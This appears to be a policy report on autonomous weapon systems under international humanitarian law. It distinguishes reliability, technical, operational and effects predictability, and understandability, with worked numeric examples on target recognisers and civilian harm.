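# Predictability, reliability and understandability of weapon systems

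## Autonomous weapons and the question of who answers for them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it normally decides where it will operate and for how long. After that, what the weapon hits depends on its sensors, its software and whatever comes within range.

Somebody activates an autonomous weapon, but unlike with a rifle, nobody chooses the specific person or object it strikes. Whether anyone answers for the result depends partly on law and partly on what the weapon's user could have known beforehand: how consistently it works, how foreseeable its behaviour and effects are, and how well the user understands it. "User" here means anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the weapon, including both the commander who orders the attack and the operator at the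 console.

### How a strike comes about

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to prevent suffering in war by promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what fighters may attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes how autonomous weapons work. Before the attack, people give the weapon a target profile, which is a general description of what will trigger it, such as a radar signature or a vehicle shape. Once the user activates the weapon, its sensors measure physical quantities like heat, movement, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, and its software compares the readings with the profile. If they match, the weapon applies force.

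In a simple air defence system, a radar detects an incoming object, and the software fires the gun if the object's speed and path both fall within set ranges. This comparison is enough for the system to "select" a target, though the word may suggest more deliberation. The definition does not require artificial intelligence either. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine detects a person or vehicle and explodes without anyone deciding that it should.

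A target profile describes a type of object. A user might, for example, send out a weapon to attack vehicles of a certain shape along a ten-kilometre stretch of road for the next four hours. The user has chosen the type of target, the area and the period, but which vehicle the weapon strikes, and exactly where and when, depends on who drives past. By contrast, the user of a cruise missile aimed at a particular bridge fixes the target, the place and the approximate time at launch, even if the missile then flies for an hour. Better intelligence can narrow the autonomous weapon's possible targets but cannot remove all the uncertainty, because the weapon matches a target to the profile after launch.

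This matters much more in some situations than in others. The crew of a warship in open sea may not know which incoming missile their gun will hit, but they can be fairly sure it will be a missile. Target profiles also differ in how well they separate military objects from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine, a profile that a merchant ship is unlikely to match. The other looks for the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, which fleeing civilians may well be driving too.

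A drone that navigates by itself while a distant pilot chooses each target does not count as an autonomous weapon, and neither does software that recommends targets to a human who then decides. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and part of that work has been deciding where to draw the line. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017, as Bruun recounts in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the group's session in September 2026, its chair distinguished two cases. If military personnel have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a category, and the system determines which members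 of it to engage, the system fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon.

People help select even an autonomous weapon's targets. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that selecting a target in military practice means narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, and that the machine typically performs only the late stages, such as matching a candidate against a profile that people have already defined. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust the phrase "the machine decided". It also means that a bad strike can result from either the human choice of category or the machine's match.

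### The weapons in use

Autonomous weapons are neither new nor especially rare. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), while another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The survey did not aim to be exhaustive and is now nine years old, so its numbers are best treated as minimums.

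Air defence systems are the most familiar type. They shoot down missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft and drones, often faster than a human crew could react. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. As Sari describes it, the system searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. Active protection systems work similarly on a smaller scale, defending a tank or armoured vehicle against incoming projectiles. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one. Some can autonomously attack radars, which they recognise by a pre-programmed radio-frequency signature.

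Most of these weapons have operated within tight limits. In 2019 the ICRC reported that they attacked objects or vehicles, mainly at sea or around military bases, that their autonomous modes mostly ran for short periods, and that the great majority stayed in one place. A human operator supervised almost all of them and could step in. Operators do not always have enough time to do so, and air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The same report found no weapon in use that attacked people directly without human authorisation, although some countries had sentry guns that identified human targets but needed permission to fire.

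Those limits are loosening. The ICRC's later paper still describes present practice as directed at objects, but it reports that both the targets and the situations of use are broadening, with mobile, offensive weapons such as loitering munitions joining the fixed defensive ones. It also notes the development of swarms, in which many units operate together, and the rapid spread of artificial intelligence into targeting. Sari expects machine learning in particular to extend autonomous targeting to surroundings that change more than the open sea or the perimeter of a base. A user on a road near a town cannot rely on empty surroundings, as the warship's crew could, to make up for what they do not know about the next target.

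### Written rules and learned models

What a user can know about such a weapon depends a good deal on how its makers produced the software.

In a rule-based system, programmers write the conditions themselves. The air defence system described above, for example, fires if an object's speed and path fall within set ranges. The same input gives the same output, and someone with access to the source code can, at least in principle, trace why. Long and complicated rules can still surprise the people who wrote them, and a system that follows its rules exactly can still fire at the wrong object if that object meets the conditions.

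Machine learning replaces the written conditions with examples. To build software that recognises tanks in camera images, developers might collect thousands of pictures, label those that contain a tank, and let an algorithm adjust a model until its answers match the labels. The finished model relies on some pattern that separated the tanks from everything else in the training pictures, but the developers may not know what that pattern is. They can test the model on more pictures, but no collection covers everything a camera will see in a war. In 2019 the ICRC noted that self-driving cars generally used learned models to interpret camera images and written rules to control the car, and a weapon could combine the two methods in the same way.

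Models also differ in whether they keep changing after training. In off-line learning, developers freeze the model before it is put into use. The ICRC found this to be the usual practice in civilian applications, because learning during use tends to produce more errors. In online learning, the model continues to adjust to the data it receives in use. As an example of what can result, the ICRC cites a public chatbot that soon began producing extremist statements.

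The distinction matters for weapons because a model that learns in use changes from the one the testers examined, possibly in the middle of an attack. A frozen model may misjudge a scene unlike anything in its training, but it remains the model they examined. States that are party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, must review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. On the ICRC's reading, they must review it again whenever learning changes how it selects or engages targets. It is hard to see how a state could keep repeating that review for a weapon that changes every hour.

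### What the law asks of the user

Three rules of IHL govern how people conduct attacks, and they apply whatever weapon an attacker uses.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

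Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian death, injury and damage that the attacker may expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the decision, not on how the attack turned out.

Under the principle of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

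To be a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally qualify by their nature. A hotel qualifies only through its use, when it houses troops, and becomes a civilian object again when they leave.

All three rules presuppose that someone assesses the target, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not yet know what the target will be when activating it. The ICRC holds that the user must make the assessment at activation for every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period of operation, taking into account all reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify concerns the actual object the weapon is about to hit, so it continues after activation and nobody can discharge it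 in full before that object has been identified. If he is right, either a human goes on checking or the machine carries out part of the verification. The ICRC insists that machines may perform technical tasks but that people must make the legal determinations. The dispute bears on who answers for a strike because it affects when the user's knowledge should be assessed.

### Four kinds of responsibility

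People who agree that "humans must remain responsible" for these weapons often mean different things by it.

One meaning of accountability is the duty to decide. Certain people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot hand that job to a device. The ICRC uses the term in this sense when it writes that those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks remain accountable for their judgements. This establishes who had to make the decision, but not what should follow if it was a bad one. The ICRC's position paper expressly leaves the difficulties of holding users to account for harm outside its scope.

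A person deserves moral blame for a death if they acted wrongly in bringing it about, given what they knew and ought to have found out. Operators may not feel blameworthy even when they are. The ICRC's 2019 report warns of a "moral buffer", in which an operator shifts responsibility onto the machine as though it were a legitimate authority.

Criminal liability requires a court, a defined offence and proof. For the gravest offences, the prosecution must generally prove what the accused intended or knew, and many cases of blameworthy carelessness do not meet that standard.

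State liability falls on a government rather than a person. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A claim against a state requires a breach of the law, but no individual has to be convicted first.

A person can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for its result. Suppose a commander carries out every check that could reasonably be expected, and a hidden software fault sends the weapon after an ambulance. The commander had the duty to decide and seems to have met it. Few people would blame the commander, and a criminal court would probably acquit. The state might still owe something to the victims, or the dispute might turn to the engineers and officials who approved the software. Work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, treats individual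 and state responsibility as separate points of dispute. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) adds that opaque and adaptive systems can hinder investigations into whether anyone broke the law, which is a practical difficulty for both kinds of responsibility.

A person answers for a strike if they had the duty to decide on it and others can fairly hold them to account, morally or in court, for how they carried out that duty. Having their name on the order is not enough. A state can be liable for a strike even if no person answers for it in this sense.

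The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions the following case, with times added here for illustration. At six in the morning, an army is using a civilian bus to move soldiers, and a user on the other side activates a loitering munition whose target profile fits vehicles of that kind. By nine, the soldiers have got off and the bus is carrying civilians on its usual route. The weapon finds the bus and strikes it, killing the passengers. Perhaps the weapon worked as its makers intended, and the bus still matched the profile. Perhaps the sensor misread a vehicle that never fitted the profile. The user may have known that the bus would return to service that morning, may have had no means of finding out, or may never have understood that the weapon could not tell soldiers from commuters. What must have been true of the weapon, and of what its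 user knew, for someone to answer for the strike?

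## What each property means

Suppose the loitering munition that struck the bus had no fault. An engineer who saw it dive on a matching vehicle on a test range would have recorded a success, even though its user may have had no idea whom it would kill. People who discuss autonomous weapons use words like "reliable" and "predictable" to describe both how a weapon performs and what its user can foresee, and they do not all mean the same things by them. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) reports that panellists at a United Nations webinar that May listed reliability, accuracy and predictability among the terms that mean different things in different communities.

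### Reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. If T is the time at which the item first fails, its reliability over a period t is the probability that T is greater than t, written R(t) = P(T > t). For a weapon that works only once, such as a mine, reliability is the share of mines that explode when triggered, after however long they have spent in storage or in the ground.

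The specification defines the required function, and performing that function may not produce a good result. Suppose a munition's specification requires it to dive on any radar that emits a certain signal. If the enemy has mounted such a radar on a hospital roof and the munition dives on it, the strike counts as a success in the munition's reliability figure. A count of failures includes only departures from the specification, so it omits mistakes in the specification itself.

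A reliability figure also applies only under the stated conditions. Firing a weapon a thousand times on a dry range in summer doesn't measure how often it works in fog against an enemy who jams its sensors. Testers would have to include fog and jamming to get that figure.

The idea of reliability suits weapons that wear out. According to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reliability and similar engineering terms have traditionally been the standard for judging weapons. Testing and field experience can give some certainty about a weapon's reliability, which declines in old, poorly maintained systems. Software does not wear out in this way. It fails when it receives an input that its makers did not handle properly, and it will often fail again on similar inputs. Its failures therefore cluster around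 particular situations, which a single failure rate can hide.

Reliability is also different from trust, since a crew may trust a gun that often jams. The dictionary definition that the ICRC quotes in its 2019 report combines being trustworthy with performing consistently well. But the panellists in Richard's account described technical reliability as measurable under specified conditions, whereas trust also depends on matters like oversight and how well an armed force limits civilian harm.

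People also confuse accuracy with these properties. In AI research, accuracy usually means the percentage of correct answers a model gives on its developers' test examples. One panellist worried that policymakers would mistake that percentage for a measure of predictability, which requires people to anticipate how a weapon will function in all the circumstances where they expect to use it.

### Knowing the process and knowing the outcome

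In its 2019 report, the ICRC describes reliability as, in effect, a measure of how often a system fails, and regards it as a concern with all complex machines. Predictability is a particular problem with autonomous ones. In the ICRC's narrow sense, predictability means knowing how the system functions and carries out a task. In its broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating the system in particular circumstances.

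An anti-personnel mine may be highly reliable, always detonating when a certain weight presses on it. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense, because the soldier who lays it knows exactly what sets it off. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because the soldier does not know who will step on it, or when, or whether that person will be a combatant or a child. The ICRC connects this unpredictability with the indiscriminate harm that mines have done in most places where armies used them, and with the 1997 treaty that banned them.

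The ICRC's other example is a loitering munition that attacks radars. It may be very reliable in autonomous mode, always detecting a radar signature, moving towards it and detonating. It may attack only one type of signature, so the user knows the process well. But the user still does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

The words "in autonomous mode" matter because a human authorises the strikes of most existing loitering munitions, as Bode and Watts found in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. An operator who looks at a particular radar and approves the dive knows which radar the munition will attack, though perhaps only a few seconds ahead.

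The reverse combination is also possible, where the final outcome is predictable but the process is not. The ICRC's description of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error how to reach a goal set by its developers, illustrates this. The ICRC compares it to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. Anyone can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can tell which route it will take, what will happen along the way or when it will arrive. In a weapon, an unpredictable process is a concern even when the final outcome is predictable, because the weapon may hit things along the way.

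The ICRC holds that a weapon system's reliability and predictability depend on the environment, how the system interacts with it, and the complexity of the task, as well as on the system itself. An aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the sky is a simpler environment than a street. Adding sensors or more complicated software generally makes a system less predictable, even if all its rules are fixed. Swarms are harder still to predict, because their units react to one another and can produce behaviour that nobody designed.

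The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without failures "or unintended effects". Taken literally, this definition would make a mine unreliable whenever it killed a child the soldier who laid it never meant to harm. Yet the ICRC calls the mine highly reliable, and its example depends on that. Its distinction between reliability and predictability works only if reliability refers to how the weapon functions, not to its effects.

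In its March statement to the governmental experts in Geneva, the ICRC (2019) defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function and what effects will result, and a footnote defines reliability as a kind of knowledge as well. That seems wrong for reliability, since a fuze with a crack in it will fail whether or not anybody knows about the crack. But predictability does depend on knowledge, because somebody has to make the prediction. The engineer who built a weapon may be able to foresee a strike that the sergeant who activates it cannot, so calling a weapon "predictable" leaves open who can predict what it will do. A person who has to answer for a strike will mostly want to talk about what they could foresee themselves.

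### Performance, actions and effects

UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel examined these ambiguities in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (September 2020), a study of predictability and understandability in military AI. UNIDIR announced the study in *Mystery Machines* (2020), writing that people remained unclear about what it meant for an intelligent system to have either property. UNIDIR (2021) later summarized the common demand as being that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. Holland Michel divides doing what people expect into technical predictability, operational predictability and the predictability of effects.

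Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance of a task in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or, if it learned from examples, on its training data. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms for AI and autonomous systems, notes that failing can itself be predictable. Technical predictability is therefore different from reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. A gun that misfired one time in five during trials and still misfires one time in five at sea is unreliable but technically predictable, so its crew can plan for the misfires.

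A system can also be reliable in tests and then perform quite differently in the field. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors. If testing shows that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers will know to look out for that. But if an infrared sensor classifies the heat from several radiators close together as people, and this never came up in testing, the soldiers would have no reason to suspect a mistake until the shooting was over.

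Holland Michel went further in a later study of data problems. In an interview-style comment that UNIDIR published with it, he called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Failures can be both inevitable and unforeseeable because a user can know that a system will eventually fail without knowing how.

Operational predictability concerns the individual actions a system takes on a mission in a changing environment. A drone that searches buildings by itself may have searched hundreds of them in tests without failing. Its operators still cannot tell whether it will turn left or right at the top of the stairs, because that depends on what is there, which they sent the drone to find out.

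For this reason, Holland Michel regards some operational unpredictability as part of autonomy itself. People give a machine latitude because they cannot specify in advance every situation it will have to deal with. The machine's actions depend on what it encounters, so uncertainty about the situations makes its actions uncertain too, even if the software follows its rules perfectly. Users can reduce this uncertainty only by limiting what the machine may do or encounter, and better engineering cannot remove it.

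*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of UNIDIR's research, puts the claim more strongly, referring to the "inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable character of autonomous weapons". The argument just given implies that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable, but not that they are inherently uninterpretable. A landmine, for example, is autonomous and easy to understand.

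The predictability of effects is how well the user can foresee what the weapon will strike, when and where it will strike, and what harm it will do. Effects can be predictable even when the weapon's actions are not, and vice versa. The Mark 24 Fido was an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on its target. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) dates its first use against German submarines to 1943. An aircrew that dropped one beside a submarine, with no other vessel for miles, could not have predicted its turns underwater but could be fairly sure what it would hit, if it hit anything. A gun that fires at every vehicle crossing a certain line acts in a simple, predictable way, but its user may have no idea who will be in the next vehicle.

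The user therefore needs to know about the surroundings as well as the weapon to foresee its effects. In the bus case, a user could have understood exactly how the munition worked without knowing when buses were due.

### Understanding a weapon and getting explanations from it

Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does. According to Holland Michel, it depends on the person as much as on the machine. The same weapon, running the same software, may be easy for an engineer to understand but not for an exhausted lieutenant. Spazian and colleagues likewise write that predictability and understandability are not fixed or universally measurable, and vary with the user's capacity and the surroundings.

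Workload is one reason for the variation. An operator watching one munition has time to notice that it has started to follow a tractor, but the same operator watching twenty while talking on the radio may see only that they are all still flying.

The interface also affects how well operators understand a distant weapon, since they learn about it mostly through a screen. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an interface gives users effective control only if its design lets them achieve their goals and they have trained on it properly. Both requirements become harder to meet as weapons grow more complex. A display that shows the image and features behind a match gives the operator more information than one that shows only "target matched", but it takes longer to read.

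Experience matters because people understand machines through a mental model, a rough picture of what the machine does and when it goes wrong. Operators build and correct that picture by using the system, but the picture can go out of date if the system keeps learning. Puscas concludes that such systems need additional kinds of training. The Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* mentions researcher Thomas Sheridan's list of seven things that lead people to trust a machine. Reliability and understandability are separate items on the list, and understandability depends on the user being able to form a mental model.

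Trust affects understanding in turn. People may dismiss correct information from a weapon they trust too little, and they stop looking for signs of trouble when they trust it too much. Soldiers do not always base their trust on their own assessment of the weapon. One panellist in Richard's account described "trust by proxy", in which junior leaders copy the confidence of their peers and superiors.

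People also need to understand different things. Zhou and Danks argue in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that intelligibility comes in different types for different people and uses, rather than being a single property. In the case of a weapon, an engineer looking for a fault may need to know which part of a neural network responded to an image. A commander needs to know that the weapon cannot tell an army truck from a civilian one of the same model. After a strike on a truck, an investigator needs to find out why the weapon chose it. Information that meets one of these needs may not meet the other two.

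Explainability is a narrower property. It is the extent to which a system's design allows someone to give reasons for individual outputs. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a user can list the questions that led to its answer. A neural network, the kind of learned model used in most image recognition, computes its answer from a very large number of values adjusted during training, and those values cannot be read as reasons. The panellists in Richard's account called explainability an unsolved problem for such models. The ICRC describes some learning systems as a middle case because they organise what they have learned in a structure that a user can query, although the amount of information may make the answer very hard to follow.

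Developers have tried to make neural networks easier to understand by adding software that generates explanations. These explanations can help an operator, but one that takes a minute to read is of little use when the operator has eight seconds to stop an attack. Puscas also warns that dashboards and similar tools bring new complications and can even compromise human control.

A system can therefore be explainable without the user understanding it. A user can also come to understand a system that gives no explanations. After several years, for example, a dog handler may know very well what the dog can smell, when it tires and what distracts it. An operator could similarly come to know how a learned targeting system tends to behave and where its limits are, without an explanation of any single output. It is harder to say whether that would be enough for someone who has to decide about an attack.

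Lack of explainability is a different problem from unpredictability, though learned models often have both. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes how to establish that such systems are fit for use, lists them separately. It describes unpredictability as a small change in the input producing a wild change in the output, and it associates lack of explainability with operators who are reluctant to trust a recommendation and engineers who struggle to diagnose a failure. Opacity is also different from autonomy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers an opaque program that identifies objects. If a developer builds it into a weapon that can engage targets by itself, its mistakes may become attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen. If the program only advised a person, that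 person would at least have a chance to catch the mistakes.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the human decisions that produced it. Richard's panellists used the word for an audit trail through a model's data, architecture and training. For a weapon, the trail also has to include who approved it, who wrote the target profile, and who activated it and where. Even with a complete log, no one might be able to explain why the weapon's network matched a particular truck to the profile.

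### The three vocabularies compared

SIPRI instead asks where the uncertainty comes from. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes practical ways to keep humans in control. According to SIPRI's summary, users can reduce unpredictability or compensate for it by limiting the weapon's parameters, such as its types of target, limiting the environment of use, and supervising the weapon while it operates. On this approach, a user may be unsure about how the system will behave, which target will appear and what the environment will contain.

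Neil Davison prepared the ICRC's 2019 report and co-wrote its report with SIPRI, so the different wording does not reflect a dispute between opposing groups. A list of sources is useful for deciding what to restrict, while a division into process and outcome is useful for working out what a commander can foresee. The table's matches between terms are approximate.

| Question about the weapon | ICRC, 2019 | Holland Michel for UNIDIR, 2020 | SIPRI, by source of uncertainty | Term used from here on |
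|---|---|---|---|---|
| How consistently does it do what its makers built it to do? | Reliability | Outside the three-part scheme | System | Reliability |
| Does it perform in use as it did before? | Narrow predictability, in part | Technical predictability | System | Technical predictability |
| What will it do next on this mission? | Broad predictability | Operational predictability | System and environment | Operational predictability |
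| What will it strike, when, where and with what harm? | Broad predictability | Predictability of effects | Target and environment | Predictability of effects |
| How and why does it behave as it does? | Narrow predictability, in part | Understandability | Outside the list | Understandability |

The ICRC's narrow sense of predictability causes the most confusion, because "knowing the process" can mean two things. For the mine, it means knowing that a certain weight will set it off, but in the ICRC's discussion of machine learning, it means knowing how a network gets from an image to an answer. A gun crew who have watched their weapon respond to thousands of radar tracks may know how it will respond without knowing how it arrives at that response. Some computer scientists deliberately combine the two, calling a model interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs.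 For clarity, the rest of this report separates them, using "understandability" for a person's grasp of the process and "technical predictability" for the machine's consistency with its earlier performance.

"Operational predictability" also has more than one meaning. Holland Michel uses it for the weapon's individual actions, while other writers use it for the weapon's effects. Richard's panellist, who called predictability a "broader operational property", seems to have meant the weapon's functioning as a whole. Two diplomats could therefore agree to require operational predictability in a treaty and still disagree about which weapons it allows. One might mean that users must be able to anticipate each action, which would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon because some uncertainty about actions comes with autonomy. The other might mean that users must be able to foresee the harm, a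 requirement that a ship's defensive gun in the open sea would probably meet.

Some definitions of "autonomous" include a claim about predictability. Puscas uses "automation" for systems that are generally deterministic and predictable, and "autonomy" for those that are less so, which makes autonomous weapons less predictable than automated ones by definition. The ICRC sees no clear technical line between the two and calls both "autonomous", so it has to show that a given weapon is unpredictable. The definition of an autonomous weapon system at the start of this report follows the ICRC in covering both.

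Broader labels do not help much. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on transparency in military AI, groups explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability under transparency. That grouping may suit a discussion of what governments should disclose, but it does not help decide whether the user of the munition in the bus case knew enough, because a weapon could be called "transparent" for having only one of these properties.

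The first recommendation in Holland Michel's study was to adopt a common set of terms, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a short outline of the study. Nearly six years later, the panellists in Richard's account were still asking for one.

*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a talk to the ICRC's own audience, objects that requirements like predictability are open to interpretation and that concentrating on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The first objection is fair, as the diplomats' treaty suggests. The second is hard to assess without knowing which kind of predictability is meant. For example, making a mine's fuze more consistent would not protect the child on the path, but knowing who uses the path might.

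### Weapons with and without each property

All these properties come in degrees, and most real weapons fall somewhere in the middle. The ratings below are rough judgements about plausible situations, not measurements. They assume a particular user and place, because the same weapon can rate differently elsewhere. Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper gun, for example, owe much of their good rating to their fixed positions. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says these positions restrict the area in which the guns operate. A reliability rating applies to the conditions in which testers measured it, so a highly rated weapon can still perform badly somewhere new.

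| Weapon and situation | Reliability | Technical predictability | Operational predictability | Predictability of effects | Understood by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in open sea, with a trained crew | High | High | High | High | High |
| The same kind of gun with worn parts, which jams at a rate the crew knows | Low | High | High | High | High |
| The same kind of gun with a learned model that recognises missiles well but gives no reasons | High | High | High | High | Low |
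| Homing torpedo in good order, dropped beside a lone submarine | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Anti-personnel mine on a path that soldiers and villagers share | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Old mines on the same path, with an unknown share of corroded fuzes | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Infrared weapon that passed its tests but fires at clustered radiators as though they were people | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
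| Failure-prone swarm that goes on learning during an attack on a town | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

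## A worked example of the properties coming apart

The high and low ratings in the last table were judgements. This section shows the same contrasts more sharply with numbers, using imaginary weapons and round figures that a reader can check by hand.

### Two recognisers

An army is choosing between two programs that classify vehicles in camera images as tanks or not tanks. Recogniser A classifies 95% of vehicles correctly, and its testers have found nothing that the other 5% have in common, so its errors look random. Recogniser B misclassifies every vehicle under tree cover and no others. In the area where the army plans to fight, 15% of vehicles are under trees, so B classifies only 85% correctly.

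A is plainly the more reliable program. To compare predictability, suppose that before each verdict the user states the probability that the recogniser will get it right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a way of marking such forecasts. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the recogniser was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − outcome)² over N vehicles

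Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score far more than hesitant ones, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

| User | Forecast that the verdict will be right | Sum over right verdicts | Sum over wrong verdicts | Brier score |
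|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of A | 0.95 every time | 95 × 0.05² = 0.2375 | 5 × 0.95² = 4.5125 | 4.75 / 100 = 0.0475 |
| User of B who does not know its weakness | 0.85 every time | 85 × 0.15² = 1.9125 | 15 × 0.85² = 10.8375 | 12.75 / 100 = 0.1275 |
| User of B who knows its weakness and can see the tree cover | 1 in the open, 0 under trees | 85 × 0² = 0 | 15 × 0² = 0 | 0 |
| User of B who knows its weakness but has only a map of the woods | 1 outside the woods, 0.4 inside | 75 × 0² + 10 × 0.6² = 3.6 | 15 × 0.4² = 2.4 | 6 / 100 = 0.06 |

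The user of A cannot tell good verdicts from bad ones in advance, so their best forecast is 0.95 every time. The user with the map knows that 25 of the 100 vehicles are in the woods, 15 of them under trees and 10 in clearings. B will therefore judge 10 of those 25 correctly, which gives the forecast of 0.4.

The less reliable recogniser can therefore be the more predictable one, but only for some users. B runs the same software in all three of its rows, yet its score ranges from worse than A's to perfect depending on what the user knows. A user who knows that B fails on vehicles under trees, but not which vehicles are under them, must still predict 0.85 and scores 0.1275, the same as the user who knows nothing.

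A's errors may well have a cause that nobody has found yet, so calling them "random" partly describes the limits of the testers' knowledge. If an engineer discovered that A fails when the sun is low behind a vehicle, users who knew this could forecast its errors much as they forecast B's, although A itself would be no different.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a principle common to engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power, that a system which fails in known ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. For a weapon, this seems right only if the user can act on the knowledge. A user who knows B's weakness can use it only on the 85 vehicles in the open, where it makes no mistakes and A would make about four. If the user sends B into a wood anyway, it will give many wrong verdicts, even if the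 user predicts them with a perfect Brier score. The user couldn't then claim that the errors were unexpected.

The Brier score, as used here, also counts every wrong verdict the same way. Missing a tank and mistaking a school bus for a tank both count as 0.

### The same recogniser in heavier traffic

A hypothetical weapon watches a road and strikes every vehicle it identifies as a tank. The two kinds of mistake it can make need separate rates. It misses 5% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The example assumes that each vehicle passes the sensor once and that the weapon has enough ammunition for every strike.

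If 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles use the road, the weapon will on average strike 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 tanks and 0.01 × 200 = 2 civilian vehicles. Civilians therefore suffer 2 of every 11.5 strikes, or about 17%. With 1,000 civilian vehicles and the same 10 tanks, the weapon strikes 10 civilian vehicles, and their share rises to 10 in 19.5, or about 51%. In general, for T tanks and C civilian vehicles:

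civilian share of strikes = 0.01C / (0.01C + 0.95T)

| Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | Civilian share of strikes | Share of all vehicles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 47.5 | 2 | 4% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 2 | 17% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% | 99.0% |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 99.0% |

The recogniser is the same in every row. Its overall accuracy improves slightly as the civilian share of strikes increases, because the extra vehicles are mostly civilian, and it classifies those most accurately. An officer who asked only for the accuracy figure would conclude that the weapon performed slightly better on the busy road.

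Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% on the busy road would lower the civilian share only from 51% to 50%. Cutting the rate of mistakes about civilian vehicles from 1% to 0.1% would lower the share to about 10%, as would clearing nine tenths of the civilian traffic off the road without changing the software.

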